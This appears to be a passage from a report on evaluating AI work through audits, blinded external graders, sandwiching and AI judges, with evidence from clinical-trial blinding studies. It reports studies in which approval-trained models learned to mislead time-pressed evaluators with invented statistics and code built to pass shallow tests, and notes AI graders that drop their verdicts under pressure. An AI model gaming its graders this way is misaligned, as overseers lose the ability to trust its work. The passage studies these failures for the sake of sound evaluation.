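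The gain from 100,000 ratings is modest, and it shrinks as users become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, falling almost to zero in the last column of the table. A company planning an audit should not count these ratings as expert verdicts. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which gives formulas for the number of expert verdicts needed, warns that doing so leads to samples that are too small.

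The correction also has to come from the same assistant and the same period as the ratings. Otherwise, it can make a ranking worse, as happened when Fiedler's experiment with AI judges used one set of error rates for two models.

Most users never rate anything, so an audit limited to rated outputs describes only those outputs. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) proposes a way to adjust for dissatisfied users being more likely to leave a rating. But it defines an output's true quality as whether a person would rate it satisfactory, so the method estimates what all users would have said, and they might all have approved the same insecure code. An audit that also includes unrated outputs avoids both the selection bias and the reliance on users' judgment.

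None of this helps if the auditors make the same mistakes as the users. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) notes that such corrections cannot remove systematic errors in the reference labels. If the auditors also forget to look for the name check, they will label the code secure, and the correction will not fix that error.

### Audits as targets

An audit is subject to Goodhart's law once a developer optimises against it. Suppose a developer tries forty versions of a prompt, each with a true error rate of 15 per cent, and audits 400 outputs from each. By luck alone, the best-scoring version will typically appear to have an error rate of only about 11 per cent. This effect is called regressional Goodhart, and the developer can correct for it by auditing the selected version again on a fresh sample.

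Training on the auditors' verdicts is riskier because the auditors then become the judges, and the assistant can earn a higher score through any kind of error they tend to overlook. A company could train on one group's verdicts and keep a separate group, with different methods, for measurement only. It would also need to replace its test tasks regularly, since the two SWE-bench sets show how quickly a popular benchmark can lose its value.

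An audit also needs a question of fact that experts can settle, such as whether a program checks a certificate. No expert can settle whether a story is moving or a design is elegant. Jenniskens and colleagues warn that forcing a panel to answer yes or no conceals its uncertainty, which can bias the results even for a factual question such as whether someone has a disease. When competent judges disagree about quality itself, reporting how they divided is more honest than treating the majority view as the correct answer. The audit can still check facts about such work, for example whether the wallpaper is washable.

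## External graders

When a task has no answer key, an evaluator can ask someone who took no part in the work to grade it. The two outside reviewers in the encryption study knew what to look for and read each submission by hand, so they found flaws that the developers had missed. An outside grader who only glanced at the code and saw it connect might have approved it, as the developers did.

### What independence consists of

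An independent grader has no share in the work, so they are not marking their own decisions. They did not hear the AI's explanations during the work, and they have no stake in the result, such as a bonus that depends on the AI doing well. They also have enough time and skill to find out whether the work is right.

An evaluator can arrange most of this by hiring strangers, showing them only the finished work and hiding who produced it. Time and skill are harder to arrange because the evaluator has to pay for them with every item. The user may also have more of both than the stranger does. A programmer who has spent an hour on a function knows it better than a stranger who has ten minutes.

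If the finished work includes the AI's argument along with its answer, the argument can persuade an external grader too, and the grader's score can then be as circular as a user's rating.

### Graders with too little time

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested graders who had nothing to gain from approving bad work but had little time to check it. They further trained two small open models to earn human-style approval. Evaluators then judged outputs from before and after this training without knowing which was which.

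One task was reading comprehension. The model received a long passage and a question with two possible answers, chose one, and wrote an argument for it. The correct answers came from groups of three to five readers with no time limit. The other task was programming, where a solution counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's hidden tests, which averaged 34 per problem.

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues recruited 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, who had three minutes per question. For the programming task, they recruited ten computing and engineering students with Python experience, who had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Accurate verdicts earned $3 instead of $1.50 for a reading question and up to $9 for a program.

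The reading model trained on two rewards. One predicted the verdicts of people who had judged similar arguments without a time limit, and the other came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, there were too few human verdicts to train on, so the researchers simulated them. In a pilot, evaluators had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the simulated reward went to any program that passed the two easiest tests. This reward correlated at 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between evaluators.

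Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness barely changed.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False-approval rate | Rise in outputs both wrong and approved (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, untimed judges | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 11 points |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 8 points |
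| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | 14 points |

The false-approval rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The last column assumes that correctness did not change. An evaluator can err by approving a wrong output or by rejecting a right one, so the increase in wrong outputs approved is half the sum of the rise in approval and the rise in errors. In programming, this increase accounts for the entire rise in approval. With the reward from untimed judges, the increase is larger than the rise in approval, so the evaluators must also have approved fewer right answers. Those evaluators were wrong 58.5 per cent of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin.

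Error rates rose for 71 to 90 per cent of individual evaluators, depending on the case, so a few gullible evaluators do not explain the result. Carelessness doesn't explain it either, because evaluators used their full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, against 540 before training).

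### How the wrong answers convinced people

The reading model invented evidence for wrong answers even before training, but the evidence was sometimes nonsensical, and some arguments began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, the arguments were more consistent and their logical errors subtler. In one example, the model supported a wrong answer about open-access publishing with invented statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason for agreeing.

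Before training, an incorrect program typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. After training, incorrect programs could pass all three to five of an evaluator's tests, which the model had never seen. One of these programs passed 26.8 per cent of the benchmark's own tests. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 per cent but looked worse to the evaluator. The trained model also split its code into fewer functions and used more complicated control flow. Evaluators who could not follow the code had to rely on their tests, which the code tended to pass. The trained model also made fewer of the mistakes that evaluators look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

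Wen and colleagues also trained models using true correctness as the reward. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

The experiment has several limits. Both models had only 7 billion parameters and are now several generations old. The reward for programming was a simulation built from easy tests, so it is not very surprising that the model learned to pass them. The two reading experiments avoid that objection because their rewards came from human judgements.

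The time limits are the most important detail for anyone planning to use external graders. The reading passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people around 15 minutes to read, but evaluators had three minutes. Readers without a time limit had set the correct answers, so people could answer the questions given enough time. The study by Wen and colleagues doesn't show how often graders with an hour would have been misled, and it didn't compare evaluators of different ability.

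*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a related change in a later experiment. After reinforcement learning from human feedback, more than 80 per cent of a model's responses received the top rating of 5. All four kinds of misleading language the study tracked, including empty rhetoric and paltering (misleading people with true statements), became much more common on a benchmark called Marketplace. The increases were smaller on political questions, ranging from about 4 per cent for paltering to 10 per cent for weasel words. The study measured misleading language, not graders' mistakes, so it supports only part of the earlier result.

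### What blinding is worth

Graders who know which work came from the AI may favour one side without meaning to. Medical researchers have measured this kind of bias directly in some clinical trials, where two people assess the same patient: one who knows which treatment the patient received, and a "blinded assessor" who does not.

Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2013), in *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes*, pooled 16 such trials with 2,854 patients. Most of the outcomes were subjective, such as the severity of wrinkles or panic attacks. Assessors who knew the treatment reported effects 0.23 standard deviations larger than assessors who did not (95 per cent confidence interval 0.06 to 0.40). They exaggerated the benefit by 68 per cent, though the confidence interval runs from 14 to 230 per cent.

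The largest gap came from a trial of two wrinkle fillers. Investigators who scored photographs without knowing the treatment found a difference of 0.47 standard deviations between the fillers, while those who had given the treatment found 1.57. The treating investigators looked at faces instead of photographs, which may explain part of the gap. In six of the 16 trials, the assessors who knew the treatment were no more optimistic than the blinded ones.

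Two graders can agree most of the time and still reach different conclusions about a treatment. In an earlier review by the same group, *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (2012), blinded and unblinded assessors agreed on a median of 78 per cent of cases. Misclassifying a median of only 3 per cent of patients was enough to exaggerate odds ratios, a standard measure of a treatment's effect, by 36 per cent. The same bias can distort evaluations of human-AI teams. Suppose an AI truly raises the share of correct work from 60 to 64 per cent, and graders who know which work is AI-assisted wrongly pass another 3 per cent of it. The improvement then appears to be 7 points instead of 4.

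Patients who report their own symptoms are the medical counterpart of users who rate their own results. Hróbjartsson, Emanuelsson and colleagues (2014), in *Bias due to lack of patient blinding in clinical trials*, reviewed 12 trials that randomly assigned 3,869 patients to blinded or unblinded comparisons. Patients who knew which treatment they were getting reported effects 0.56 standard deviations larger than blinded patients did, more than twice the bias of unblinded assessors. Two of the trials also had blinded observers assess the patients, and their assessments did not show this exaggeration.

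That comparison needs caution because all 12 trials studied alternative medicine, ten of them acupuncture. In the other two, the bias was only 0.17 and could have been due to chance. In most of the trials, the estimate effectively compares a sham treatment with no treatment, so some patients may really have felt better. Users' satisfaction can likewise be real even if the work is no better. Knowing the treatment also changed who stayed in the trials. Control patients who knew they were getting nothing were 1.79 times as likely to drop out, much as some developers declined to join METR's second study.

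A much larger study, *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020), compared blinded with unblinded trials across 142 meta-analyses and found no average effect of blinding. Its measure was the odds ratio from unblinded trials divided by the odds ratio from blinded ones, so a figure below 1 means unblinded trials exaggerate the benefit. For assessors judging subjective outcomes, the figure was 1.01 (0.86 to 1.18). For patients reporting their own outcomes, it was 0.91, but the interval was wide enough (0.61 to 1.34) that a large bias in either direction is possible.

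This study compared different trials, which may differ in many ways besides blinding. Most of those differences disappear when two assessors judge the same patients. Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, pooled such within-trial comparisons for yes-or-no outcomes and got a ratio of 0.86 (0.81 to 0.92), which they consider evidence of moderate certainty. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports a negligible effect for subjective and objective outcomes combined, but finds an effect for subjective outcomes alone. Together, these results suggest that blinding makes a modest difference on average and can matter a great deal when the grader has to use judgement. Moustgaard and colleagues, whose own result was negative, still recommend keeping blinding as a safeguard.

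We can't infer from medicine whether graders would be biased for or against AI. Doctors usually hope that the new treatment works, but some graders dislike AI. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people rated the same advice lower when they thought an AI had written it. Hiding the source protects against bias in either direction.

Blinding the person who records a score doesn't help if somebody else supplies it. *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* reviewed 52 trials and found that 44 reported blinded assessors, yet 26 relied on questionnaires that patients filled in themselves, so at least 18 must have done both. The same problem arises when an outside firm collects users' satisfaction scores, because the users still supply them.

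### Blind comparison by experts

OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* uses blinded graders who have much more time and skill than Wen and colleagues' evaluators had. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues collected its 1,320 tasks from people in 44 occupations with an average of 14 years' experience. The tasks are pieces of real work, such as a legal document, a slide deck or an engineering design, and take an expert about seven hours on average.

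For 220 of these tasks, the researchers asked other experts in the same occupation to compare deliverables. Each grader saw the request, any reference files and unlabelled work by models and people, and decided which was better. Comparisons took more than an hour on average. The researchers ran each model three times per task and had three people grade every result. The best model in the published test, Claude Opus 4.1 from 2025, matched or beat the human expert in 47.6 per cent of comparisons.

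Even careful blinding can fail to hide which model produced a file. The researchers removed model names from the files but left the content and style alone. An experienced grader could have guessed the source because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself as Grok.

Experts also often disagreed with one another. The researchers scored each verdict as 1 for the model, 0 for the person and 0.5 for a tie, and measured agreement as 1 minus the difference between two verdicts. Agreement averaged 70.8 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent expected from two graders tossing coins. Some of the disagreement is probably legitimate, because graders considered style, format and relevance as well as correctness, and professionals can reasonably weigh these differently.

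GDPval compares models with people and does not test human-AI teams, although it estimates how much time experts might save by trying a model first and fixing its work. Its grading method would work well for evaluating teams. Experts could compare work done with the AI against work done without it, as long as they saw only the deliverable and not the conversation that produced it.

### Sandwiching

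Experts can also grade people who are trying to get good work out of an AI that knows more than they do. Ajeya Cotra proposed this design in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), and researchers call it sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of the non-experts who use it and the experts who check the result. The non-experts work with the AI without help from the experts, who only score the final answers. If the team does nearly as well as the experts, the non-experts have found a way to use the model's knowledge without being misled by its mistakes.

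Bowman and colleagues tried this in 2022 in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Participants answered difficult exam questions, and reading questions under a time limit, while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant. The benchmarks' answers replaced the experts. The teams did substantially better than either the people or the model alone, but fell short of expert performance.

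Later experiments tried to help the non-expert by having two sides argue. In a 2023 study by Michael and colleagues, people judged answers to reading questions without access to the full passage. They chose the right answer 84 per cent of the time after a debate between two human experts, and 74 per cent after hearing a single expert who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Khan and colleagues (2024) used AI debaters and reported that human judges were 88 per cent accurate with a debate and 60 per cent accurate without one.

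These results suggest that the right kind of help can make up for some of a grader's lack of knowledge. But Wen and colleagues point out that most studies of AI assistance for graders do not test it on subtle, misleading errors, the kind that training on approval produces. Sandwiching also requires experts who are reliably better than the team, and such experts become harder to find as models improve.

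### What an outsider does not know

The usual objection to external graders is that they don't know what the user needed. Someone who wants a script to rename some files once doesn't need thorough documentation, but a grader applying their own standards might mark the script down for lacking it.

This objection is strongest for work that depends on unwritten knowledge. Patwardhan and colleagues largely avoid it through their choice of tasks. The person who wrote each task put its context into the request, and graders considered 89 per cent of the requests well specified. The benchmark excludes tasks that require a lot of tacit knowledge or communication between people, though these make up a large part of the work in a real office.

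An external grader can still be someone who knows the project. The maintainers who reviewed AI-written code for METR had not helped write it, but they knew their own projects. A colleague of the user could also grade the work, provided the evaluator hides which work used AI.

Users can also pass on their needs by saying in advance what a good result must contain. The post *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* recommends having experts list the information that matters for each request and letting an AI search the outputs for it. It also notes that people refine their standards as they grade, and that some standards depend on outputs they could not have imagined beforehand. A list written before the session may therefore leave out something the user legitimately came to want.

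Giving the user and the grader different questions solves much of this problem. The user can judge whether the script does what they wanted, and the grader can judge whether it will delete the wrong files. A grader who finds a serious fault can report it to the user, who may know why it doesn't matter.

### AI models as graders

An AI grader can read a long document in seconds and costs far less than an hour of an expert's time. If it starts from a blank conversation, it also has no memory of the session. Whether it has enough skill depends on the task, and it may share weaknesses with the AI whose work it grades.

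GDPval includes an experimental GPT-5 grader that compares two deliverables using an expert-written rubric. It agreed with human graders 65.7 per cent of the time, about five points below the rate at which human graders agreed with one another. Agreement was lower for work by OpenAI's more capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that models often favour their own responses. People also found strong models' work harder to tell apart from that of human experts, so self-preference is probably not the whole explanation.

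The grader also couldn't reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, for reasons such as having no internet access or being unable to run languages other than Python. The researchers do not consider it a full substitute for experts.

Adding AI graders helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose three graders each miss 20 per cent of flaws. If their mistakes are independent, a majority vote misses about 10 per cent. If all three miss the same flaws, the vote still misses 20 per cent, and their unanimous verdict looks more trustworthy than it is. Schroeder and colleagues found that Llama's labels matched GPT-4's better than they matched those of unaided people, so it is risky to assume that models make independent mistakes.

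AI graders can also change their judgments under pressure. Wu, whose study of choice blindness was discussed with user ratings, also asked language models to choose between two answers and then pressed them to change their choice. Across 13 models, the median rate of switching was 91.4 per cent. Most of the models had readily corrected a message that misstated their choice without pressure, so they could identify what they had chosen but still abandoned it when pressed. For some models, this ability depended on having access to their earlier reasoning. Without it, DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false account 51.7 per cent of the time, up from 1.5 per cent.

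An evaluator should therefore not let the user or the AI under test argue with the grader. Text inside the work, such as a claim that the code has passed a security review, might have a similar effect, though Wu did not test this.

Other biases are easier to control. A grader may favour whichever answer comes first, so evaluators can swap the order and treat a changed verdict as a tie. EvalAssist, an IBM tool for building AI judges, runs this kind of check automatically. Graders also commonly favour longer answers, and swapping the order doesn't correct for that.

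### When a person corrects an AI judge

Companies often have a person oversee an AI judge by reviewing its score for each output and correcting any they disagree with. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* argues that this arrangement fails because people anchor on the score they just saw, especially under time pressure.

Suppose an AI judge gives 1,000 verdicts, of which 200 are wrong. A reviewer who sees the verdicts corrects 50 of the wrong ones and accepts the rest. The company records 95 per cent agreement between the reviewer and the judge, although the judge is right only 80 per cent of the time. If a second reviewer grades the same outputs without seeing the verdicts, and is right 90 per cent of the time with mistakes unrelated to the judge's, the two will agree only 74 per cent of the time. That lower figure is much closer to the judge's actual accuracy.

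The error can then feed back into the judge if the company uses the reviewed verdicts as examples for it to follow, because 150 of those examples will be wrong even though a person approved them. The score is circular here as well, but the AI influencing the human is the judge, not the assistant under test.

People also sometimes change their own verdicts to match the AI judge's. Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Human and LLM Judgments*, watched 15 practitioners use EvalAssist, which shows the user's expected verdict beside the AI's and reports whether they agree. When the two differed, participants sometimes rewrote the criteria or switched to another AI judge, and sometimes changed their own verdict. That change can be sensible, since the AI's explanation may raise a valid point, but agreement reached this way is not evidence that the judge is right.

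As with answer keys made with AI suggestions, the remedy is to have people grade a random sample without AI help. This is slow, and two people may interpret the same rubric differently, but it is the only one of these arrangements that can show how often the judge is wrong.

### How human graders are exposed to Goodhart's law

Regressional Goodhart affects human graders because they disagree and evaluators can collect only a limited number of verdicts. With one comparison for each of 220 tasks, chance would typically move a win rate by about 3 points. GDPval's repeated grading reduces the variation from disagreement between experts, but not the variation from the choice of tasks.

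The programming experiment by Wen and colleagues is good evidence of extremal Goodhart. Simple tests worked reasonably well on programs from the earlier model, where most faults showed up at once. Training then selected for programs that passed simple tests, after which passing was much weaker evidence that a program was correct.

Causal Goodhart comes from presentation, which can raise a grader's score without improving the work. A prompt that made GPT-5 check its formatting and avoid excess wording raised its win rate on GDPval by 5 points. Much of this was real improvement, since over half of its PDF files had contained stray black squares. The win rate alone can't show how much of the gain came from fixing faults and how much from looking more professional. Graders still react to style even when blinding prevents them from reacting to a label.

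The adversarial form has the strongest support. In the reading experiments, training on approval led the model to argue more convincingly for wrong answers, and evaluators who had no part in the work and did not know its source approved more of those wrong answers. More time and better tools should make evaluators less vulnerable to this, though no experiment here measures by how much.

### How AI graders are exposed

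A consistent bias in an AI grader, such as a preference for its own style, is a bigger problem than random error, because averaging the results of many runs reduces only the random error. A company that picks the highest-scoring of many models will then partly select for what the grader prefers.

The most telling evidence for extremal Goodhart comes from Wu's experiments with corrupted labels. Reversing half the labels made the preference model rely more on length, and the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 to 0.39. Selecting the top-scoring answers from such a grader would mostly yield long ones.

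An AI grader's preference for familiar style might also let a developer raise an assistant's score by having the grader's own model rewrite the answers, with no change in substance. The lower agreement on OpenAI's models in GDPval is consistent with such a preference but doesn't prove it, because GDPval didn't test the same work rewritten in different styles.

Adversarial Goodhart is the most serious risk, because developers can query an AI grader millions of times during training. Wen and colleagues' reward models for the reading task were AI graders that imitated human judgement, and training against them produced answers that misled people as well. A second AI grader with similar training might well have approved those answers too. OpenAI has made its GDPval grader public, so other researchers can use it cheaply, but any developer can also optimise against it.
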